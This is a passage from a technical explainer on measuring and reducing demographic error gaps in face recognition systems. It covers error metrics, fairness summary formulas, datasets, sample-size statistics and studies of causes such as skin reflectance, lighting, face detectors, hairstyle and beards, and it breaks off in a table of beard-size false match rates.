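# Reducing demographic error gaps in facial analysis: data rebalancing, fairness-aware training and post-hoc adjustment

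## How face systems reach a decision, and where their errors differ by group

Facial analysis is the automated extraction of information from images of faces. Its best-known branch, face recognition, tests whether two images show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border gates to check passports, and police to search mugshot databases. Another branch, attribute classification, labels a face with a property such as gender, age band or hair colour, without identifying anyone.

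Both kinds of system make more errors for some demographic groups than for others. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed this for commercial gender classifiers in their 2018 audit *Gender Shades*. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka showed it for most of the 189 recognition algorithms they tested at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

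An error gap is the difference or ratio between groups' error rates. It means little without the type of error and the system's settings, because a group can have a higher rate of one error and a lower rate of another. Grother and colleagues cite a study of US mugshots in which four algorithms wrongly matched African Americans to other people more often than they did Caucasians, but failed to recognise African Americans less often.

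### From photograph to decision

A recognition system first has to find the face, a step called detection. Yucer, Tektas and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias within Face Recognition*, describe a common detector, MTCNN, that works in three passes. A small network proposes regions that might contain a face, a second network refines them, and a third makes the final decision and locates the facial features. The software then aligns the face by rotating, scaling and shifting it to a standard position, so that the eyes and mouth fall on roughly the same pixels in every image.

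A neural network then converts the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 512) that represents the face. Developers train the network on a large collection of photographs labeled by identity, adjusting it to place images of one person close together and images of different people far apart. The people in that collection are almost never the people the system is later used on, so the network has to learn a general way of telling faces apart, and what it learns depends on which faces the developers collected.

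To compare two photographs, the system computes a similarity score from their embeddings. A usual choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is high when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The system declares a match if the score reaches a preset threshold. According to Grother and colleagues, the vast majority of systems use one fixed threshold, whatever the camera, lighting or demographic group.

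Group differences in error can arise well before the system compares faces. Poor lighting can leave a dark-skinned face underexposed, and a camera with a narrow field of view can cut off the top of a tall person's head. Changing the recognition network cannot restore detail the camera did not record.

### Verification, search and classification

One-to-one verification answers a yes-or-no question: does this traveller match this passport photograph? Testers measure it with mated pairs (two images of the same person) and non-mated pairs (images of two different people). At a threshold T, the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR) are:

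FMR(T) = non-mated pairs scoring T or above ÷ all non-mated pairs

FNMR(T) = mated pairs scoring below T ÷ all mated pairs

The true match rate (TMR) is one minus the FNMR. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. A group's FMR usually covers pairs in which both people belong to that group.

Failures earlier in the pipeline also affect these error rates. When an algorithm cannot extract an embedding from an image, NIST gives every comparison with that image a score of zero, which raises the FNMR and slightly lowers the FMR. A system that often fails to find the faces of one group will therefore look slightly better on false matches for that group, which is one reason to read the two rates together.

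One-to-many search, also called identification, compares one face with a whole database. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns at least one candidate at or above the threshold. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is how often a search for someone who is in the database returns that person; testers may also require the person to appear among the top few candidates. In some investigations, police set the threshold to zero and have the system return, say, the 50 closest faces. Every search then returns candidates, so the FPIR is 100% and the outcome depends on the human who reviews the list.

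Errors in the two tasks put different people at risk. A false non-match at a phone or border gate makes the legitimate user try again, while a false match lets an impostor in. In a search for fraudsters or suspects, a false positive can put an innocent person under suspicion.

An attribute classifier labels a single image without comparing it to another, so its simplest error rate is the share of faces it labels wrongly. For a yes-or-no attribute such as smiling, the true positive rate is the share of smiling faces labelled as smiling, and the false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces labelled as smiling. These rates are shares of faces, whereas an FMR is a share of pairs. Grother and colleagues complain that commentators widely cited findings about gender classifiers as evidence against face recognition, which works differently. Their complaint is fair, and for the same reason,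 fixing a gender classifier does not show that a recognition system has been fixed.

### A small shift in scores, a large gap in errors

Suppose the similarity scores of non-mated pairs (images of two different people) are normally distributed in groups A and B, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in both. The mean is 0.10 in group A and 0.16 in group B, so the system scores different people in group B as slightly more alike on average.

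With the threshold at 0.38, group A's mean lies 0.28 below it, or 3.5 standard deviations, and about 0.00023 of a normal distribution falls above the threshold. Group B's mean lies 0.22 below, or 2.75 standard deviations, and about 0.0030 falls above. Group B's FMR is therefore about thirteen times group A's.

Very little of this would show in an overall accuracy figure. The system correctly rejects 99.98% of non-mated pairs in group A and 99.70% in group B. The ratio is large because false matches come only from the far tail of the distribution, where a normal curve falls away very steeply. For the same reason, a stricter threshold makes the ratio worse even as it makes both error rates better:

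| Threshold | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | Ratio B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.0062 | 0.040 | 6.5 |
| 0.38 | 0.00023 | 0.0030 | 13 |
| 0.44 | 0.000011 | 0.00023 | 22 |

At a threshold of 0.44, group B has the same FMR that group A had at 0.38. But if mated scores in both groups have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, raising the threshold from 0.38 to 0.44 increases the FNMR from about 0.0007 to 0.0047, nearly sevenfold. Applying the new threshold to everyone causes these extra false rejections in both groups.

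Searching a database creates more chances for error than comparing two faces. If everyone in a database of 100 people is from the same group as the person searched for, and the comparisons are independent, a threshold of 0.38 gives a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of about 2.3% for group A and 26% for group B. With 1,000 people, the rates are 21% and 95%. This calculation does not apply to every search algorithm, because some do not work as a series of one-to-one comparisons.

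Real scores may not follow a normal curve, and the exact ratio depends on the shape of the tails. But NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that false positive rates vary between groups even when the photographs are good, because an algorithm's score distribution for one group is shifted relative to another's. One possible cause is under-representation of a group in the training images. False negatives depend much more on image quality.

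### How researchers assign people to groups

Every group error rate depends on who is counted as a member of the group. There are several ways to decide this, and each loses some information.

Asking people to describe themselves respects how they identify, but it requires contact with them, which rules it out for most photographs collected from the web. The answers are also social categories. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* that such categories shift over time, differ between regions and may not capture how faces vary.

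For web photographs, annotators or software usually judge the group from the image. The categories tend to be very broad and differ between datasets. DiveFace, for example, puts people from India and sub-Saharan Africa in the same class, while other datasets separate them. Yucer and colleagues call the choice of categories in much of this work subjective, arbitrary and largely undocumented. Such a label records how somebody perceived a face, and the person pictured might well disagree with it.

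Government records often list country of birth but not race. Grother and colleagues used country of birth as a proxy for race in three of their four photograph collections, and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration to make the proxy reasonable. It still misses ethnic differences within a country and misclassifies people whose ancestry differs from that of most people born there.

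Skin tone seems like a more objective alternative. The most common measure is the Fitzpatrick scale, which the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced in 1975 to set doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin disorders. It originally had four types, all for white skin, and later gained two for darker skin. Doctors assign a type by asking how a patient's skin burns and tans, but computer vision researchers have mostly had raters guess the type from photographs.

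Howard and colleagues compared Fitzpatrick type and photographs with calibrated colour-meter readings of facial skin from 345 volunteers. Even when the volunteers answered the proper question about burning and tanning, their Fitzpatrick type explained only 48% of the variation in measured skin lightness, while whether they called themselves Black or White explained 72%. Across pictures of the same person taken with different cameras, the apparent lightness of the face varied by 38 or 39 units on average, about three times the 13-unit difference between the average Black and the average White volunteer. Photographs gave good estimates only under tight control. With one camera, fixed conditions and a correction for a grey background, their correlation with the meter readings was 0.92, compared with 0.45 for the loosely controlled photographs.

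Errors of this size can lead researchers to identify the wrong cause. The same team simulated match scores that depended on gender, age and skin lightness, but not on race, and then fitted statistical models to see which factors they would identify. When lightness was measured with the colour meter, 97.2% of the models included lightness and 16.5% included race. When it was measured from the loosely controlled photographs, 29.2% included lightness and 99.6% included race.

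The Monk Skin Tone Scale, which Google released with the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten shades and covers darker skin in more detail. It was designed for judging images. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues found that annotators' ratings agreed with Monk's own, even in difficult lighting. But ratings differed systematically between annotators in different parts of the world, so the team recommends collecting more ratings per image, from annotators in a mix of regions. Like every measure of skin tone, the scale doesn't capture differences in eyelids, nose, lips and hair, any of which may affect a recognition system. Yucer and colleagues would rather label those features directly, although they concede that this takes skilled annotators and a much more complicated evaluation.

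### The main datasets

A handful of public datasets account for much of the research on narrowing error gaps:

- Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), from Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, is a verification test with about 3,000 people and 6,000 image pairs in each of four groups: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian.
- Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) is a verification test with 20,000 images of 800 people, in equal numbers across four ethnic groups and two genders.
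- BUPT-Balancedface is a training set of about 1.3 million images of 28,000 celebrities, 7,000 from each of the four RFW groups.
- BUPT-Globalface is a training set of more than 2 million images of about 38,000 celebrities, with unequal group shares that come closer to those in the real world.
- CelebA holds about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as smiling or blond hair, and serves mainly for work on attribute classifiers.
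- FairFace holds 108,000 images with labels for gender, age and seven racial groups.
- The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB) consists of official portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and is the test set behind *Gender Shades*.

Some of these datasets overlap with other collections, which can spoil an experiment. RFW shares images with MS-Celeb-1M, a very widely used training set, so a network may have been trained on the same faces used to test it. RFW's creators offer a list of non-overlapping images for this reason. BUPT-Balancedface also comes from MS-Celeb-1M. Its group labels rely on nationality and a commercial face-analysis service, and some are wrong, so its groups are only approximately balanced.

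### Where engineers can intervene

Kotwal and Marcel (2025), in *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, group remedies by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing methods modify the data. One team used a generative network to create several racial versions of each person in a training set while preserving the person's identity. It then trained the recognition network on a balanced set without recruiting new volunteers.

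In-processing methods change how a model is trained. Many recognition networks are trained with a margin loss, which requires a set angular gap between the embeddings of different people. Mei Wang and Weihong Deng used reinforcement learning to choose the gap separately for each racial group, aiming to separate faces equally well in every group.

Post-processing adjusts a trained network's embeddings, scores or thresholds without changing the network itself. In the example above, an engineer could subtract 0.06 from every score between two members of group B. Both groups would then have an FMR of 0.00023 at the threshold of 0.38. But the subtraction would also lower group B's mated scores, raising its FNMR from 0.0007 to 0.0047 while group A's stayed the same. The system would also need group labels for both faces in every comparison. Kotwal and Marcel warn that collecting these labels costs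 money and may breach privacy or anti-discrimination law, and that predicting them with software will sometimes lead to the wrong correction.

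## Measuring the gap between groups

To measure an error gap, a tester chooses the type of error that matters and sets one threshold for everybody. The tester then computes the error rate for each group, including combined groups such as Black women, and summarises the results.

ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024), a standard for measuring error gaps between demographic groups, requires testers to write a plan before they begin. In it they must list the groups and error rates of interest, state how large a gap they want to be able to detect, and justify their sample size. This makes it harder to run many comparisons and publish only the flattering ones. The standard leaves limits on the size of a gap to regulators and buyers.

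### One error, one threshold

The right error to measure depends on the use. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless login, also certifies systems for checking identity remotely. According to its *Bias in biometrics*, it assesses bias in these systems by comparing false rejections across skin tone, age and gender. That makes sense where the main worry is shutting out legitimate customers, but false positives matter more in a police search.

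The tester then fixes a threshold. For its false-positive tables, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003. *DenseFace* (2026) uses the threshold at which Caucasian pairs have an FMR of 0.001. *Fairness in Biometrics* (de Freitas Pereira and Marcel, 2020) sets its threshold on a separate collection of images that includes all races, because a deployed system has to use one threshold for everyone. Any of these choices is acceptable, but results at different thresholds are not comparable. In the earlier example of groups A and B, the same system had an FMR ratio of 6.5 at one threshold and 22 at another.

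Averaging performance over all thresholds can lead a buyer to choose the wrong system. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) compares two well-known recognition networks, ArcFace and FaceNet. FaceNet had the higher area under the ROC curve (0.985 against 0.979), which summarises performance across all thresholds, but ArcFace recognised more of the mated pairs at an FMR of 0.001. A buyer who plans to run the system at a strict threshold should therefore prefer ArcFace.

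### Which groups and which pairs

Measuring error rates separately by race and by sex can miss the subgroup with the highest rate. Suppose that, per 100,000 non-mated pairs, a system makes 1 false match for white men, 3 for white women, 3 for Black men and 12 for Black women, with equal numbers of pairs in each group. The average rate is 2 for white people and 7.5 for Black people, a ratio of 3.75. The ratio between women and men is also 3.75, but the ratio between Black women and white men is 12.

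The number of groups grows quickly when attributes are combined. NIST uses five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, which makes 50 groups. With so many groups, researchers can combine the gaps into one result in many ways, and *Beyond base metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as a modelling choice that they often overlook.

The choice of non-mated pairs matters as much. Two people of different sexes usually look less alike than two people of the same sex, so random pairing adds easy comparisons and lowers the FMR. NIST therefore pairs people of the same sex, age band and region. Tests that pair people within groups still vary in difficulty. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the RFW dataset contains the hardest within-group pairs its creators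 could select, whereas BFW contains random ones, so an FMR from RFW does not estimate how often two random strangers would match.

Kotwal and Marcel point out that group comparisons assume the groups are alike in everything but the demographic attribute, and that researchers rarely stress this. If one group's photographs come from a worse camera, the measured gap includes the camera's effect. ISO/IEC 19795-10 advises against inferring a person's group from the same image that the system will compare. Lens distortion, for instance, could affect the match score and also make a face look wider or narrower, which could change the group assigned to it. Much research on web photographs doesn't follow this advice.

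### Formulas for summarising the gap

NIST's 2019 report gave error rates for each demographic group. According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), researchers then looked for ways to condense such rates into a single number. The formulas below use D for the number of groups and apply the same threshold to all of them.

The simplest summary divides the highest FMR by the lowest:

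worst-to-best ratio = max FMR ÷ min FMR

It is easy to understand, but it depends on only two groups, and one group with an unusually low error rate can make it very large. If a group has no false matches at all, it is undefined. Dividing by the geometric mean of all the groups makes the result less sensitive to a single good group, though a zero still breaks it:

worst-to-geometric-mean ratio = max FMR ÷ (FMR₁ × FMR₂ × … × FMR_D)^(1/D)

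The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, takes the difference between every pair of groups:

G(FMR) = [D ÷ (D − 1)] × [Σᵢ Σⱼ |FMRᵢ − FMRⱼ|] ÷ [2D² × mean FMR]

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all groups have the same error rate and 1 when a single group has all the errors. The factor D ÷ (D − 1), where D is the number of groups, corrects for a downward bias when there are few groups. ISO/IEC 19795-10 includes the Gini coefficient and the geometric-mean ratio for tests with more than two groups. The same formulas work for the false non-match rate (FNMR).

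Other measures merge the two kinds of error, with a weight α between 0 and 1 for false matches. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel's fairness discrepancy rate (FDR) uses plain differences, and a value of 1 means no gap:

FDR = 1 − [α × (max FMR − min FMR) + (1 − α) × (max FNMR − min FNMR)]

Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, tried this measure on error rates that they had copied by hand from NIST's report on 126 algorithms. They wanted a measure with a clear minimum and maximum, one that still works when a group has zero errors, and one in which both kinds of error contribute in an intuitive way. The FDR fails on the last point, because false match rates are usually so much smaller than false non-match rates that they barely affect it. They proposed the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE), for which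 0 means no gap:

GARBE = α × G(FMR) + (1 − α) × G(FNMR)

Academic papers most often report the standard deviation of accuracy across groups:

standard deviation = √[Σᵢ (accuracyᵢ − mean accuracy)² ÷ D]

None of these gap measures shows whether a system is accurate. Vemury and Howard (2022) point out in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* that a system that declares every pair a match has an FMR of 100% in every group, and so scores as perfectly fair. They propose considering accuracy and fairness together and discarding any algorithm that another one beats on both. Applying this method to NIST's figures left nine candidates. One had an FNMR of 0.38% and a GARBE of 0.37, and another had an FNMR of 0.22% and a GARBE of 0.54, so the buyer still has to choose between fewer errors and a smaller gap.

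### Two invented systems

Here are two invented systems, P and Q, each tested on four groups at one threshold. False matches are per 100,000 non-mated pairs.

| Group | False matches, P | False matches, Q | FNMR, P | FNMR, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 10 | 2 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| C | 10 | 2 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| D | 10 | 10 | 2.0% | 2.6% |

For the combined measures, α is 0.5. For accuracy, the test has equal numbers of mated and non-mated pairs.

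| Measure | P | Q | Smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-to-best FMR ratio | 10 | 5 | Q |
| Worst-to-geometric-mean FMR ratio | 1.8 | 3.3 | P |
| Gini coefficient of FMR | 0.29 | 0.50 | P |
| GARBE | 0.24 | 0.29 | P |
| Fairness discrepancy rate | 0.9950 | 0.9970 | Q |
| Standard deviation of accuracy | 0.19 points | 0.12 points | Q |

The result is a three-three split. P has the higher worst-to-best ratio because group A does unusually well, while Q has the higher Gini coefficient because group D does much worse than the other groups.

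On false matches alone, there seems to be little reason to choose P over Q. P makes five times as many false matches in groups B and C, and no fewer in D. It makes fewer only in A, which was already among the best-served groups. P's Gini coefficient is lower mainly because three groups now share the high error rate. Narrowing a gap by making better-served groups worse off is called levelling down.

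The combined measures also have problems. The FMR gap accounts for only about 1% of the shortfall from 1 in either system's fairness discrepancy rate, and making P's FMR gap ten times as large would lower its score by just 0.0004. GARBE's ranking depends on α, the weight on false matches, and Q scores better than P if α is below about 0.36. According to Vemury and Howard, the 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 19795-10 deprecated aggregate measures of this kind, and the published standard covers them only in an informative annex. That seems right, because reporting each error separately gives evaluators less room to choose a convenient weight.

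### Research on metrics that disagree

Fime, a company that tests and certifies payment and identity systems, worked with academic partners to study 19 fairness metrics under a range of real-world conditions in *When fairness metrics disagree: operational implications for face recognition systems*. Different metrics led to different conclusions, and the best choice depended on the type of bias being assessed. Sanon (2026) generalizes this finding in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, stating that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias in these systems.

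This matters to Fime because a certifier has to pass or fail a product. In an earlier poster, *Biases evaluation for biometric system certification*, Sanon, Di Manno and colleagues set out to develop an evaluation rule that would meet FIDO and ISO requirements and try it on systems they already knew to be unfair. Without a known answer, a disagreement between two metrics does not show which one is wrong. As a remedy, the 2026 study proposes a framework for choosing metrics to suit the case. A vendor could still pick whichever metric makes its product look best, unless the certifier chooses the metric beforehand.

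*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026), a different study with a similar title, is much weaker evidence. Alsayed sorted people in a face dataset into four groups by the first letter of their names and computed an index of disagreement between metrics. The index was about 1.1, where 0 means full agreement. But in the results given for one threshold, the four groups rank in the same order from best to worst on accuracy, false positives and false negatives. The index seems to treat high accuracy and low error as disagreement. Applying its formula to those results gives about 0.9, but only about 0.02 if accuracy is first converted to an error rate.

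### Why separate thresholds hide the gap

The standard deviation of accuracy for P and Q above uses one threshold for all four groups, but published figures usually don't. Under the common protocol for RFW, researchers choose a separate threshold for each group to maximize its accuracy, then compare those accuracies.

In the earlier example, the non-mated scores of groups A and B had means of 0.10 and 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Suppose their mated scores have means of 0.70 and 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The best threshold is then about 0.37 for group A and 0.43 for group B. With these separate thresholds, each group has an accuracy of 99.96%, so the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups is zero. But if a border gate uses a single threshold of 0.38, group B's false match rate is thirteen times group A's.

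The separate thresholds have cancelled exactly the shift in scores that causes the gap, which a single threshold cannot do.

*DenseFace* reports that a network trained with the CosFace loss had a lower standard deviation on RFW than one trained with the AdaFace loss, which is usually read as less bias. But the non-mated scores still shifted between racial groups. Linghu and colleagues call results from separate thresholds overly optimistic and strongly discourage their use, though they report them to allow comparison with older work. Most papers in the field still report such results, so a small standard deviation on RFW is weak evidence of how fair a system would be in use.

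### How many pairs a comparison needs

At a strict threshold, false matches are so rare that a test of 100,000 pairs may contain hardly any. Even if there are none, the true FMR could still be as high as about 0.00003.

Say a tester compares a million independent non-mated pairs in each of two groups, and finds 10 false matches in one and 20 in the other. The second group's FMR looks twice as high. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.8 to 18.4 false matches for the first group and from 12.2 to 30.9 for the second, so the two overlap. Overlap alone does not settle the matter, and it is better to compute an interval for the ratio itself. With a and b false matches in equal numbers of pairs, an approximate one is:

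(b ÷ a) × exp(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

For 10 and 20 false matches, the interval for the ratio runs from 0.94 to 4.3, so the true ratio could be 1, meaning no gap, or more than 4. With ten million pairs per group, and 100 and 200 false matches, the interval narrows to between 1.6 and 2.5.

A test's ability to detect a gap in false match rate (FMR) depends on the number of false matches, and adding pairs helps only by producing more of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one group's FMR is double another's, a test needs about 25 expected false matches in the group with the lower rate. That requires 25,000 non-mated pairs per group at an FMR of 0.001, and 2.5 million at 0.00001. Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) has 6,000 pairs per group, including mated pairs.

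Small counts also exaggerate gaps. If four groups have the same true FMR, and the tester expects 10 false matches in each, chance alone will usually produce a worst-to-best ratio of around 2. With 50 groups, the ratio will be larger.

Comparing 2,237 people with one another, using one photograph of each, gives about 2.5 million pairs. These pairs are not independent, because each photograph appears in 2,236 of them. A single blurred picture, or a person who resembles many others, can therefore cause many false matches. Getting the same number of fully independent pairs would take about 5 million people.

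The size of the problem depends on the correlation ρ between the outcomes of two pairs that share a person. With n people, N pairs and a false match rate of p, the variance of the estimated FMR is:

[p(1 − p) ÷ N] × [1 + 2(n − 2)ρ]

A group of 1,000 people forms 499,500 pairs. If the pairs were independent and the FMR were 0.001, the 95% interval would run from 0.00091 to 0.00109. Now suppose that ρ, the correlation between pairs that share a person, is 0.001. After one false match, the chance of a false match in another pair containing one of the same people is then 0.002 instead of 0.001. This triples the variance and widens the interval to between 0.00085 and 0.00115, so the 499,500 pairs give only as much precision as about 167,000 independent ones.

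One remedy is to resample people instead of pairs, using a form of the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique. The tester draws a random set of people from the group, allowing repeats, and recomputes the FMR from their comparisons, leaving out any between two copies of the same person. After a thousand or more draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling pairs would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow.

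### Measures for attribute classifiers

ISO/IEC 19795-10 does not cover attribute classifiers, such as systems that estimate gender or age, and researchers measure their gaps in other ways.

Equalized odds is the condition that the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) are the same in every group. A common measure of how far a classifier departs from it is the larger of the two gaps:

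equalized-odds gap = max(max TPR − min TPR, max FPR − min FPR)

Suppose a smile detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% in one group, and 90% and 12% in another. The TPR gap is 5 points and the FPR gap is 7, so the equalized-odds gap, defined as the larger of the two, is 7 points. Some papers report the average instead, which would be 6, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

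Worst-group accuracy is simply the lowest accuracy in any group:

worst-group accuracy = min accuracy

In this line of work, a "group" often combines the label with a demographic category, such as blond men. Making predictions worse for the other groups can shrink the equalized-odds gap but cannot raise worst-group accuracy.

The accuracy gap and the equalized-odds gap can give opposite impressions of the same classifier. Suppose a hair-colour classifier finds 60% of the blond people in each of two groups and wrongly labels 1% of the others as blond. Its equalized-odds gap is zero. But if 5% of the first group and 50% of the second are blond, its accuracy is 97% in the first group and about 80% in the second, because it misses 40% of blond people and their share of the second group is ten times as large.

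## Finding what causes the gap

A gap in error rates can have several causes, and each needs a different fix. Adding training photographs of a group will do little if the real trouble is a camera that underexposes dark skin. These are the main candidates, each with a test that helps to separate it from the others:

- Too few training faces from a group: retrain the same network with more of them, change nothing else, and see whether the gap shrinks.
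- Poor exposure or camera angle: photograph the same people again with better lighting or a camera at the right height.
- Hairstyle, facial hair and make-up: compare only images in which these are alike across groups.
- Wrong identity labels: have people check the highest-scoring non-mated pairs and the lowest-scoring mated pairs, correct the labels and recompute the error rates.
- Real similarity between faces within a group: see whether extra false matches remain in excellent photographs, whichever faces the network was trained on.
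- A test set that is harder for one group: match the groups' images on pose, brightness and quality, choose the pairs in the same way, and run the same system again.

Ordinary photo collections rarely show what causes an error gap, because lighting, pose and hairstyle vary along with race and gender. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) argue in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* that such collections support only conclusions about correlation. To show a cause, researchers have to change one feature while holding the others constant, or at least match the groups on that feature.

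### What the type of error suggests

The type of error is a first clue to the cause. False negatives depend mainly on image quality, while shifted scores produce extra false positives even in good photographs. According to NIST, false negatives rise when dark skin is underexposed, when fair skin is overexposed, or when nobody adjusts the camera for a very tall or short person, which leaves the face at an angle. NIST attributes false positives mostly to anatomical similarity.

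If a group has a high false non-match rate (FNMR) but an ordinary false match rate (FMR), the camera is the first thing to check. If the group's FMR is high on good portraits, the network is a more likely cause.

This division doesn't always hold. In research that Kotwal and Marcel review, better image quality narrowed the gap between African American and Caucasian people mainly by removing very low mated scores, which is consistent with NIST's account. But they also describe work on database searches in which blur and low resolution produced more false matches.

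### Skin reflectance and the camera

*Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of eleven commercial systems on 363 volunteers in a controlled environment. Each system took its own photographs, but a single commercial algorithm did all the matching. The researchers estimated how much light each volunteer's skin reflected, then fitted linear models to see how reflectance, gender, age, height and eyewear affected the similarity scores for pairs of photographs of the same person.

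Darker skin was associated with lower mated scores and slower transactions. Skin reflectance had the strongest net effect and predicted the results better than self-reported race. The effect varied between systems and almost vanished in the most accurate one. Since the volunteers and the matching algorithm stayed the same, this variation is good evidence that image capture causes much of the difference. The study looked only at mated scores, so its results don't apply to false matches.

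The same group later repeated the analysis with 148 combinations of camera and algorithm. Sirotin and Vemury (2021) report that 61% of the best-fitting models included the lightness of the face and only 6% included race. Gender appeared in 46% of the models, with men scoring higher. It appeared in fewer than half as many when the reference photograph was a good one taken the same day. They therefore attribute the gender effect to changes in appearance over time.

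A cleaner way to find a cause is to swap one part of the system. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, tested two kiosks for processing travellers on 624 volunteers. One kiosk failed to get a usable picture of 2 people, the other of 44. The team suspected the software that finds the face, so they ran three free detectors on the better kiosk's photographs:

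| Detector | Faces missed, kiosk photographs | Faces missed, posed enrolment photographs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV Haar cascade (the type in the worse kiosk) | 8.36% | 0.32% |
| Dlib | 4.02% | 0% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% |

In the team's model, with other factors held equal, the OpenCV detector's estimated failure rate was 0.28% for the lightest skin and 24.34% for the darkest. Height mattered most for Dlib, whose estimated failure rate rose from 0.02% for the shortest people to 22.80% for the tallest. The failures required both an old detector and loosely controlled photographs, so testing only on posed portraits would have missed the problem, and changing either the detector or the photographs could have prevented nearly all of them.

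### Skin tone and false matches

If dark skin itself caused false matches, dark-skinned people should appear more often in the pairs of photos most likely to be falsely matched. Krishnapriya and colleagues tested this on African American men in MORPH, a large collection of mugshot-style photographs. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review by researchers at the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology, describes their test.

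The researchers compared a sample of non-mated pairs scoring just above the threshold for an FMR of 1 in 10,000, where false matches occur, with a sample from the middle of the score distribution, where they don't. Three people rated each face on a six-step scale from light to dark. The ratings were almost the same in the two samples for both networks tested. In a second experiment, the researchers corrected the colours against the grey background, used six raters plus an automatic measure, and got the same result.

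Studying one racial group was sensible because it separated skin tone from other differences between racial groups. But the raters put almost no faces in the two lightest categories, so the experiment compared medium skin with dark skin. Skin tone could still have an effect across the full range.

Krishnapriya's result is compatible with Cook's, because a badly exposed photograph of a dark-skinned person can make a system miss a true match without making it confuse that person with someone else.

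### Brightness and head pose

Exposure can also affect false matches. In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022) sorted photographs from a real operation into five bands, from strongly underexposed to strongly overexposed. With two matchers, the FMR was higher when both faces were too dark or both too bright, and lower when the two differed strongly in brightness. They suggest adjusting the lights until facial skin has a brightness of 160 to 205 on a scale of 0 to 255.

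In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) measured how far brightness could explain the gap in mated scores between Caucasian and African American women. They expressed the gap as d′, the distance between the two score distributions in units of their standard deviation. Choosing images with the same median brightness cut d′ by up to 46.8%. Matching the whole spread of pixel values cut it by up to 57.6%, which still left at least two-fifths of the gap. Mean scores rose in both groups, so the gap did not narrow at the expense of either group's scores.

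Wu and Bowyer examined test sets including RFW and BFW and concluded, according to Kotwal and Marcel, that equal numbers of people and images across demographic groups are not enough, because brightness and head pose also matter. Controlling for these does not remove every gap. In *On the “Illusion” of Gender Bias in Face Recognition*, Kurz, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite a test set that keeps pose, quality and brightness within a reasonable range, on which men's true match rate was still 4.86% higher than women's.

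### Hairstyle, make-up and facial hair

Long hair covers part of the face. In the MORPH dataset, the visible face takes up 25% to 45% of the picture for most women and 45% to 70% for most men. In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero and colleagues (2021) masked every image to the same region, then paired each woman's photograph with a man's that showed nearly the same area of face. Women's false non-match rate became equal to men's or slightly lower, among both African Americans and Caucasians, but their false match rate stayed higher.

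*The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) reports that the gap largely disappears once the test images are balanced for how hair covers the face. Kurz and colleagues read that result more narrowly, saying that the difference shrank a lot for mated pairs but not for non-mated ones. Their reading agrees with what Albiero's team found.

Make-up mostly affects mated pairs as well, since a person who wears it in only one of two photographs is harder to recognise. Facial expression plays a smaller part. When *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) kept only neutral faces, mated and non-mated scores moved further apart for both sexes, more so for women, but women's accuracy remained lower.

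Kurz and colleagues make the boldest claim, that the gender gap is caused by social convention and not biology. They had an algorithm search 40 labelled attributes, such as hair colour and eyeglasses, for combinations that shrink the gap when men and women share them. For some combinations the gap vanished. This does not rule out biology, because one of the attributes is a square face, which is anatomical, so matching on the list can remove biological differences too. A search through so many combinations can also find some that work by chance. A combination would be convincing if it also closed the gap for people not used in the search.

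Facial hair changes both kinds of score. Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues (2023), in *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias*, trained a network to outline facial hair and applied it to about 91,000 MORPH photographs of 17,674 men. They set a threshold for each racial group that gave an FMR of 1 in 10,000, then split the pairs by beard size:

| Non-mated pair | FMR, African American men | FMR, Caucasian men |
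|---|---|---|
| Both with a large beard | 0.00042 | 0.00095 |
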